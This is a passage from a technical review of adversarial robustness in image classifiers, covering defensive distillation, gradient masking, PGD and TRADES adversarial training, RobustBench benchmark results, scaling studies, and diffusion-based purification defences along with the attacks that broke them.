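Gu and Rigazio had tried to protect networks by penalising sensitivity to the input. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, pursued a similar aim with a different technique. Distillation trains one network to reproduce the probabilities of another. It uses a softmax with a temperature $T$, which divides every class score $z_i$ before the probabilities are computed:

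$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a first network at a high temperature, say 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same shape to match those probabilities at the same temperature. To classify new images, the defender sets the temperature back to 1.

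The attack changed a few pixels to pure black or white to produce a chosen wrong label. Defensive distillation reportedly reduced its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues attributed the drop to smaller gradients, which distillation had reduced by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. Papernot and McDaniel added in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the method also stopped FGSM.

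In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that the gradients were small merely because the network's scores were large. Training at temperature 100 divides the scores by 100 before the softmax, and the network compensates by making them about 100 times larger. When the division is removed after training, the softmax receives these enormous scores and returns a probability of practically 1. Scaling up the four-pixel classifier flattened its output in the same way without moving the boundary between the classes. Multiplying its score by 100 makes the gradient of the loss about $2\times10^{19}$ times smaller. In a distilled network, many gradients are so small that a computer rounds them to zero.

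The attacker can divide the scores by 100 again. With that change and two other small ones, the original attack produced the chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and altered 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner caution that they had tuned the attack to the distilled network, so the comparison doesn't prove that distillation made the network easier to attack.

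Carlini and Wagner then introduced three new attacks, one for the L2 norm, one for the L∞ norm and one for the number of altered pixels. All three succeeded on every image, whether or not the network was distilled. High-confidence examples made on an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one. FGSM still failed against the distilled network after they divided the scores by the temperature, and they couldn't explain why. Someone who had tried only this sensible-looking adaptive attack would have concluded that the defence worked. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original method and proposes a variant.

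### Seven of nine defences at one conference

By 2018, testing defences with many-step attacks was standard practice. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their inventors claimed could withstand white-box attackers. Seven depended on obfuscated gradients, the team's term for gradient masking caused by a defence's design. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits that each defence's inventors had set.

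Some of these defences had no usable gradient at all. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, much as a thermometer shows a temperature. Its inventors wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. To attack such a defence, Athalye and colleagues run the image through it as usual, but compute the gradient as if a smooth function stood in its place. For a cleaning stage $g$ that returns nearly the same image it receives, the smooth function can be no change at all:

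$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

The gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The new attack reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding on CIFAR-10 from a reported 50% to 0%. The encoding's inventors had reported 80% when they combined it with adversarial training. The attack reduced that to 30%, well below what PGD training achieves without the encoding.

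Other defences made random changes, such as resizing each photograph by a random amount and padding its edges, so a single gradient described only one random outcome. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many outcomes, which cut the resizing defence's accuracy on ImageNet from 32.8% to 0%. The same technique would apply to the noise averaging that Gu and Rigazio tried in 2014. A third group of defences, including two built on generative models, relied on long chains of computation through which gradients shrink or explode.

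The two defences that didn't obscure their gradients both used adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=0.031$, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't get its accuracy below what its inventors had claimed. The other defence kept 15% at half that $\varepsilon$, about what its inventors had reported.

Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks on them. Knowing about obfuscated gradients had improved the tests but hadn't made them reliable.

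### What a failed attack proves

One warning sign of gradient masking is that adversarial examples made on another network succeed more often than a white-box attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so the white-box attack must be missing some adversarial examples. The thermometer encoding results showed this sign before anyone broke the defence. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack and 67% under examples from another network. Another sign is the failure of an attack that can change an image without limit. Such an attack could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so if it fails, it must be defective. An unlimited attack had a 0% success rate against one detector that Athalye and colleagues studied, but they fooled the detector with high-confidence adversarial examples that didn't take it into account.

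Although each sign shows that an attack is weak, an attack can be weak without showing any of them. All the attacks in a test may miss the same weakness, and their results will then agree. In Pan's collapsed networks, for example, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% during the collapse, in line with accuracy under FGSM, while ten-step PGD exposed the failure. A tester who compared only FGSM, which takes one step, with three-step PGD would have seen nothing strange. In one of Pan's runs, even ten-step PGD on the validation images missed a collapse.

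A re-attack gives an upper bound on robustness. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$,

$$\text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \Pr[\text{every } a\in\mathcal{A}\text{ fails}]\ \le\ \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Pr[a\text{ fails}].$$

Suppose one attack fools 60 of 100 images and another fools 50, with 30 images in common. Separately they leave accuracies of 40% and 50%, but together they fool 80 images, so the true accuracy is at most 20%. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting this way, image by image. Adding attacks can only lower this upper bound, and no number of failed attacks turns it into a guarantee. The 47% for PGD training is also an upper bound, but it deserves more trust than most because skilled, motivated people tried to lower it.

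Most of the original defences of 2013 and 2014 never went through this process. The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020 tested defences from recent conference papers, and apart from the check for label leaking, no later attack on the original networks appears to have been published. This hardly matters for the Boltzmann machine and the autoencoder cleaners, which had already failed under the attacks of 2014.

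Attacking a defence again matters more when it seemed to help a little, but nobody seems to have re-attacked the Deep Contractive Network, the ImageNet classifier with an extra class for fooling images, or the RBF network, which had low confidence on its mistakes. Weak gradient masking may explain part of the contractive network's gain. Defensive distillation strengthens that suspicion, because it also shrank the gradients and added almost no robustness.

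## What benchmarks and scaling studies show about adversarial training

Of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, the one that best withstood attack had developed directly from the experiments of 2014. Like Goodfellow and colleagues, its inventors trained a network on adversarial examples regenerated at every step, but they made the examples with PGD instead of FGSM. The most robust image classifiers are still trained this way. Measurements from the past decade show how much robustness the method provides and what its drawbacks are.

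### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues began with the goal and only then chose an attack. They looked for weights that minimise the worst loss within the budget, the min–max objective that one-step training only approximates. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the change that hurts the network most. The outer minimum is the defender's problem, which is to choose weights that keep even this worst loss small. Statisticians have studied such min–max problems since the 1930s. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no permitted change can fool the network on it. Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues estimated it with PGD. Their training loop works as follows:

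1. Take a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within the budget.
3. Keep the weights fixed and take several gradient steps that raise the loss, returning to the permitted region after each.
4. Compute the loss on the resulting images and adjust the weights to reduce it.
5. Go on to the next batch and attack again from new random points, using the new weights.

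Step 4 treats the attacked images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is worst. FGSM training did the same, and networks learned weights that led FGSM to harmless points. Treating the images as fixed does no harm if the attack finds the true maximum. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, states that for a smooth loss the gradient at the worst point gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

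Using many steps and random starts makes the attack less likely to miss a weakness. For the one-pixel classifier with a ripple, a random start exposed the weakness half the time, so a network trained on attacks with random starts would have had to remove it.

The third change was a larger network. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained on PGD examples they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to resist the attack. A network needs a more complicated boundary to separate whole regions around the training images than to separate the images themselves. This supports Kurakin and colleagues' guess that their ImageNet network had been too small for many-step training.

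In the main MNIST experiment, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01, with a perturbation limit of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, it took seven steps of size 2, with a limit of 8, on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The CIFAR-10 network was ten times as wide as the standard version.

| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
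| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD attack tried | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

These results show none of the usual signs of gradient masking. Multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks beat black-box ones. But the MNIST figure was still falling as the attacker added steps and restarts, so the true value is probably lower than 89.3%. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels also make it an easy case, as the rounding experiment showed. The network's robustness dropped sharply soon after the perturbation budget passed the 0.3 used in training.

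Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST (from 99.2%) and by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 (from 95.2%). Mądry and colleagues still concluded that secure networks were within reach.

### TRADES

PGD training attends only to attacked images. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, which lets the defender choose a balance between clean and robust accuracy. A network can fail under attack because it already misclassifies the clean image, or because it classifies the clean image correctly but has a decision boundary within the budget. TRADES has a term for each:

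$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, $p_\theta(x)$ is the list of class probabilities for $x$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one list is from another. A larger $\beta$ increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

Like the penalty in Gu and Rigazio's Deep Contractive Network, the second term discourages the output from changing when the input changes a little. But TRADES compares the output at the image with the output at the worst point the attack can find, so a network can't keep the term small merely by flattening its output at the training image. In the four-pixel example with a budget of 0.1, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.62 to 0.43, a divergence of 0.08. Multiplying the weights and constant by ten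 flattens the output at the original image, but the attack then lowers the probability from 0.993 to 0.047, and the divergence rises to 3.0.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, cites evidence that gradient masking occurs with TRADES under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and $\beta$.

### A common test

Until 2020, most researchers chose the attacks used to test their own defences, and a badly tuned attack makes any defence look good. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removed that choice by using four attacks with no settings to tune. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defences and found that robust accuracy was lower than in earlier tests for all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

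AutoAttack counts an image as safe only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues illustrate this in *RobustBench* with 50 CIFAR-10 images, 46 of which a network classified correctly. The first attack fooled the network on 19 of those and the second on one more, leaving 26, or 52% of the 50. An ordinary PGD attack on the same network and images had left 58%.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that has ranked defences with AutoAttack since 2020. To keep a fixed test meaningful, Croce and colleagues accept only defences that generally have nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and don't run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude most designs that obscure gradients. Croce and colleagues also invite anyone to submit a stronger attack on a listed network, and want the ranking to reflect the lowest accuracy any attack has produced.

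Some published robustness figures fell considerably when retested for the leaderboard. One 2020 entry had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, which dropped to 53.42% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack's figures may also be too high, since Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defences.

### From 46% to 74% on CIFAR-10

At the standard budget of 8/255, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% in Mądry and colleagues' own test to nearly 74%. The table shows this rise using Croce and colleagues' results. A name like WideResNet-70-16 means that the network has 70 layers and is 16 times as wide as a basic design.

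| Year | What the developers used | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | PGD training | ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 49.25% |
| 2019 | TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | A much larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Additional photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
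| 2023 | 50 million better synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More training data accounts for most of the improvement. Four of the rows use the same network, and its robust accuracy rises by 13.6 points between the first and the last. Some of that comes from changes in the training recipe, but in one 2020 study, extra photographs alone added nearly 9 points. Robust accuracy also rises with network size. With the 100 million synthetic images of 2021, a small ResNet-18 reached 58.50%, WideResNet-28-10 reached 63.38% and WideResNet-70-16 reached 66.10%.

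The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. They help even when the generator has been trained only on the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs as the classifier. They probably help partly by reducing robust overfitting, because a network that rarely or never sees the same picture twice has much less opportunity to memorise its training set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) illustrates robust overfitting with a ResNet-18 trained on PGD examples. The network's robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first cut in the learning rate, then falls substantially as training continues.

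The recent record-holders use generative models only to supply training images for an ordinary discriminative classifier. Nobody tested this use in 2014, when Goodfellow and colleagues asked whether a generative model could withstand attack as the classifier itself.

#### Which result is the best?

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks a different network first, with 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy. That network uses MeanSparse, a 2024 technique that suppresses small variations in the internal values of an already adversarially trained network. In Croce and colleagues' tables, the same network has only 73.10% robust accuracy and ranks second, behind the unmodified version at 73.71%.

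The lower figure is probably more accurate. The tables don't explain the difference, but the leaderboard accepts lower results from new attacks. On ImageNet, Bunzel also reports a higher figure for the best MeanSparse network (62.12%) than the leaderboard does (58.92%). Every MeanSparse network in the leaderboard's tables scores slightly below the unmodified network on which it appears to be based. If stronger attacks produced those scores, the technique's apparent gain came from making AutoAttack less effective, not from moving the decision boundary.

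### How far can scale go?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented the 73.71% network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They wanted to know why robust classifiers still misclassify many attacked images from CIFAR-10, a small and thoroughly studied dataset, and whether more computation would fix this.

Adversarial training with ten PGD steps and TRADES takes about nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, where one pass takes an image through the network once. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three passes, one to compute the output and two to compute the gradient for the weights. An adversarial step takes 27, of which 21 are for the attack and six are for the TRADES loss and its gradient.

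To find out how the money is best spent, they trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on seven synthetic datasets of different quality. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic and real images and would be 0 for a perfect match. Theirs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images and showed almost every image only once. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

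$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{p}}+\frac{B_F}{D^{q}}+E_F.$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. The last term, $E_F$, is the loss that remains however large they become. Both $B_F$ and $E_F$ depend on image quality, and better images lower $E_F$. The formula predicted the losses for two datasets that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit, which is good evidence that it works within the range they tested.

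According to the formula, when computation increases tenfold, the network and the dataset should each grow about threefold. The previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the computation used to train it. A network of 79 million weights trained with the same computation reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point higher. Another network, trained only on synthetic images, reached 71.7%.

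The best result came from a WideResNet-94-16 trained on 300 million different synthetic images, with one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Some images appeared more than once, so the network saw about 500 million in all. Training took over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, and the result beat the previous record by about 3 points.

#### A plateau near 90%

The fitted formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of 2024.

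These predictions are much less certain than the advice on network size. By the team's cost formula, the largest training run used in the fit took about $2.5\times10^{20}$ operations, and $10^{30}$ is four billion times larger. The predicted plateau also depends partly on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted three formulas to the data, and only two include a floor on the loss. For one of the better datasets, that floor is 0.55 or 0.56. The third formula, a plain power law, predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ operations, which is below the floor in the other two. Researchers can't yet run experiments large enough to distinguish between these formulas.

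The estimate of $10^{30}$ also depends on today's training methods. Better algorithms could change it, which is why Bartoldson and colleagues call for them. Still, the estimate makes it hard to believe that scaling up current methods alone will solve even CIFAR-10.

### Images that people misread too

A floor in the loss could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked images are impossible to classify. To find out which, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members labelled the attacked versions and recorded whether their confidence was high or low. The language model GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

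The people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. If we assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, average human accuracy over the whole test set is 90.46%. The claim that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure.

A separate count gives a smaller share. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 28% of those that fooled the network and 7.3% of the test set. Some showed no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most raters chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown.

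This happens because a robust network is hard to fool without changing what the picture shows. Attacks on ordinary networks usually leave a picture looking the same to a person with time to study it. CIFAR-10 pictures are also only 32 pixels on each side, so changing every pixel by 8/255 can erase or add much of the visible detail.

The study had only three participants, all members of the team, so it is too small to settle the size of the effect. They found some of the pictures hard and made mistakes even before any attack, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean ones. The 90% figure doesn't measure human robustness in the strict sense, because the attack targeted the network. An attack designed to fool people might lower their accuracy further. The figure's match with the predicted plateau may also be partly luck, given how far the prediction extrapolates.

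A network that misclassifies an invalid image hasn't been fooled in the relevant sense, because people no longer see the original class in it either. A robust accuracy of 100% is therefore the wrong target on this benchmark, and 73.71% should be judged against a ceiling of 90%.

Removing the invalid images doesn't narrow the gap between the best network and people. With all images included, the network scores 73.71% and the human estimate is 90.46%, a gap of 16.8 points. Without the invalid images, these rise to 79.49% and 96.46%, a gap of 17.0 points. The network still gets 1,902 recognisable pictures wrong, so bad labels don't explain why the problem remains unsolved.

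### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without stating what the same network would achieve after ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 186 networks listed on RobustBench, using several baselines. The table gives the average drop in clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and budget | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best ordinary network | Loss against a matched design | Loss with exact matches only |
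|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 |

The measured loss of accuracy from adversarial training depends heavily on the baseline. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network reaches 99.5% accuracy, but it also has a stronger design, so comparing a robust network with it combines the accuracy lost to adversarial training with the accuracy lost to using an older design. A buyer choosing between products may care about that total, but comparing networks of matched design shows the effect of adversarial training itself.

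Even these matches are rough. For about half of the 184 matched networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for exactly the same design and used that of a related one. For example, he compares WideResNet-70-16 with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34%. The baseline also depends on how the ordinary network was trained. Bunzel's baseline for WideResNet-28-10 is 96.0%, while Croce and colleagues list an ordinarily trained network of that design at 94.78%. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network loses 2.3 points against the first figure and 1.1 against the second.

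That loss is far below the CIFAR-10 average because the average covers years of weaker methods. Robust CIFAR-10 networks published in 2020 had a mean clean accuracy of 84.56%, compared with 93.16% for those published in 2023. But the comparison with baselines also understates the loss for the newest networks, because they trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images and their baselines did not. Bunzel proposes training ordinary versions of the same networks under a common procedure, which would give a much cleaner estimate.

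Developers can also recover some of the lost clean accuracy by combining networks. MixedNUTS, a 2024 method that mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on the leaderboard. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the leader's, but its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

The loss of accuracy on clean images is much harder to dismiss on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small pictures in 100 classes. The leading network there correctly classifies 75.22% of clean images and 42.66% of attacked ones. There are theoretical reasons to expect some loss, but the difference between datasets and the improvement since 2020 suggest that much of the measured loss depends on data and training methods.

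### ImageNet

ImageNet networks have become much more robust since 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues' network had almost no resistance to many-step attacks. Croce and colleagues list a PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2019 with 29.22% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The current leader at the same budget, a Swin-L transformer from 2024, has 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% clean accuracy.

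Extra training data explain less of the rise on ImageNet, where Bunzel notes that 29 of the 30 robust networks used none. Newer designs and better training recipes seem to account for most of it. A ResNet-50 from 2020 has 34.96% robust accuracy, while ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of about the same size, reached 49.46% in 2023. Larger versions of the same design reached 57.70%.

This leaderboard also includes one-step training with the random-start method of Wong and colleagues. It gives a ResNet-50 26.24% robust accuracy on ImageNet, only 3 points below the PGD-trained ResNet-50 from 2019, though clean accuracy is 7 points lower. On CIFAR-10 it gives a small network 43.21% robust accuracy. This repaired version of the 2014 method produces real robustness on photographs, but its robust accuracy on ImageNet is less than half that of the best current networks.

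### The newest methods

Bunzel found no networks from after 2024 on RobustBench. Work in 2026 has mostly added small components to existing networks, and the gains should be interpreted carefully.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaces a network's final layer with one that measures the distance between an image's features and a centre for each class. The RBF network of 2014 did something similar with raw pixels, while Wang uses the features of networks already trained adversarially. In Wang's tests, the new layer raises the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' best network from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowers its clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. On a sample of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it raises the 2024 leader's robust accuracy from 58.3% to 60.6%.

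If it holds up, 76.4% is the highest robust accuracy yet on CIFAR-10, but there are good reasons not to accept it yet. Wang's layer assigns images to classes in a way that obscures gradients, so he tested it with an attack built from two smoother stand-ins for the layer, and with another that uses no gradients. He found that an earlier version had seemed robust because of gradient masking. The centres also depend partly on the other images that the network processes at the same time, so the same image can be classified differently depending on which others are processed with it. Nobody else appears to have attacked the system yet, and similar designs have a discouraging record.

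Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module that scales a network's internal values up or down. With a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%. About two-thirds of that gain disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, where accuracy rises from 44.28% to 47.28%. Two older modules in the same comparison improve accuracy under 20-step PGD but slightly reduce it under AutoAttack.

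### What one budget can't show

A leaderboard scores networks by the share of images they still classify correctly under attacks of up to one fixed size, or budget, and this can rank them in a misleading order. Suppose that fooling one network always takes a change of 7.9/255, while fooling another takes 0.1/255 on half of the images and 8.1/255 on the rest. At a budget of 8/255 the first scores 0% and the second 50%, although an attacker needs nearly twice as large a change on average to fool the first. A modest increase in the average distortion needed to fool a network, like that of Gu and Rigazio's contractive networks, could therefore leave its RobustBench score unchanged.

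Small differences in rank also mean little. First and second place on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard are 0.12 percentage points apart, which amounts to six of the 5,000 images its instructions specify for testing.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises a different objection, that changes of 8/255 are too large to be realistic. Simple detectors spot AutoAttack's examples almost perfectly at that budget, so a real system could reject them before classification. The objection is fair for AutoAttack's examples, which weren't designed to evade detectors, but weaker for an attacker who tries to evade them. Athalye and colleagues had already fooled one detector.

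The admission rules also limit the conclusions, because they exclude defences that use randomness or run an optimisation while classifying, including many modern attempts to clean images with generative models. A high rank at 8/255 under the L∞ norm does not establish robustness to other kinds of change, such as rotations, fog or a printed sticker.

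## Generative models and pretraining tested again

The generative models that failed in 2014 were weak by later standards. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a Boltzmann machine that its inventors considered unsuited to producing realistic samples, and Gu and Rigazio cleaned images with an autoencoder of only three hidden layers. A better model of the data might have succeeded. Researchers have since tried far better ones to clean images, classify them directly and learn features before training on labels.

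### Autoencoders, pixel models and GANs

Purification tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image by passing it through a generative model or denoiser before classification. *MagNet* (2017) introduced a purifier built from autoencoders. It rejects images far from the data manifold and moves the others towards it. Gu and Rigazio had trained their main cleaner on one network's adversarial examples, but MagNet's training used no attacks, so the purifier couldn't simply have learned one attack's pattern. On MNIST, it rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, at every strength tested. However, the attacker didn't know about MagNet, so this was a static test like the one in 2014.

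Carlini and Wagner defeated MagNet with only slightly larger changes to the images. They knew that the defence used autoencoders but not its exact weights. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes attacks using the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels) that succeeded without any knowledge of the defence. Carlini and Wagner also used an existing attack to fool APE-GAN, another purifier, on every image.

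PixelDefend uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so assigns every image an explicit probability. PixelDefend argued that adversarial examples mostly have low probability under this model. Its purifier therefore looks for the most probable image within the perturbation budget of the input, choosing one pixel value at a time. PixelDefend reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, but dismissed an attack on the whole system as too computationally demanding, partly because gradients vanish over so many steps. Athalye and colleagues avoided the vanishing gradients by running the purifier normally and computing the gradient as if it had returned the image unchanged, which reduced accuracy to 9%. They also found that adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained classifier gave no more robustness than the classifier had alone.

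Defense-GAN replaces the image instead of editing it. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator $G$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. Defense-GAN searches for the $z$ whose image is closest to the input, and classifies that image:

$$\hat x=G(z^*),\qquad z^*=\arg\min_z\|G(z)-x\|.$$

Its inventors attacked the whole system by backpropagating through this search. Even with no limit on how much they could change an image, they fooled the most vulnerable version on only 30% of MNIST images, which suggests that the attack was faulty.

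Athalye and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own images:

$$\text{minimise }\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2+c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ is low when the classifier gets the image wrong. They succeeded on every digit. The changes had an average L2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, because the generator can already produce them, and its accuracy would be 0%. In the two-pixel example from earlier, such an attack moves along the band of data and never leaves it.

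Defense-GAN resisted attack better than it would have with a perfect search. Its search is imperfect and often moves an adversarial example to a slightly different image, which the classifier gets right. The attack that had worked on PixelDefend reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy only to 55%, with L2 changes of up to about 4.0. This remaining robustness comes from errors in the search, so it is weak evidence for the principle behind the defence, and a more accurate search could make the defence weaker.

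### DiffPure

Diffusion models made the idea look much stronger. They are closely related to the denoising autoencoders of 2008, which move a noisy image towards more typical ones. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for this correction as Alain and Bengio derived for autoencoders. A diffusion model learns the correction at many noise levels, so it can start from heavy noise and work back to a detailed picture.

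Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, turned this into a defence called DiffPure:

1. Add Gaussian noise $\eta$ to the possibly adversarial image $x_a$, giving $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. Each step moves the image towards more typical ones and adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

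The amount of noise matters most. The CIFAR-10 setting makes $\alpha$ about 0.90 on the usual schedule, so pixels on a scale from −1 to 1 keep 95% of their value and gain noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That is about five times the largest change an attack limited to 8/255 can make. Less noise may leave the attack in place, while more noise destroys details the classifier needs.

Nie and colleagues supported the method with two theorems, neither of which shows that it works. They proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean images. The same is true of any two distributions, including those of cat and dog pictures. They also proved that, with high probability, the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean image $x$ satisfies

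$$\|\hat x-x\|_2\le\|x_a-x\|_2+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma}-1}\;C_1+\gamma\,C_2.$$

Here $\gamma$ grows with the amount of noise, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The bound is smallest when $\gamma$ is zero and the purifier does nothing. It limits how much damage purification can do, but it doesn't guarantee that purification removes any of the attacker's change.

With a WideResNet-28-10 classifier on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. This was 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same design trained without extra data. On ImageNet, it kept between 40.9% and 44.4% at 4/255, depending on the classifier. Neither the purifier nor the classifier was trained on adversarial examples.

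In a control experiment, Nie and colleagues removed the noise without adding fresh noise at each step. Accuracy under attack fell from 70.64% to 39.86%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. They concluded that randomness makes the defence stronger, but the result should have raised doubts, because randomness could also have made their attack weaker.

### Better gradients

Attacking DiffPure properly takes a lot of memory, because backpropagation normally stores the result of every denoising step. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory. The method is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on a numerical solver.

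Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a cruder approach that worked much better. They removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagated through those, then tested the resulting images on the full defence. They ran PGD for 200 steps, averaging the gradient over 20 random purifications at each step. DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with theirs. *ADBM* (2024) confirms this with a method that recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, under which DiffPure's accuracy with 100 denoising steps was 45.83%.

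Lee and Kim's results also depended on the choice of attack. Even with the better gradients, AutoAttack left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, almost 17 points more than PGD with averaging did. AutoAttack is a sensible default for ordinary networks, but it can badly overstate the robustness of a defence that uses randomness.

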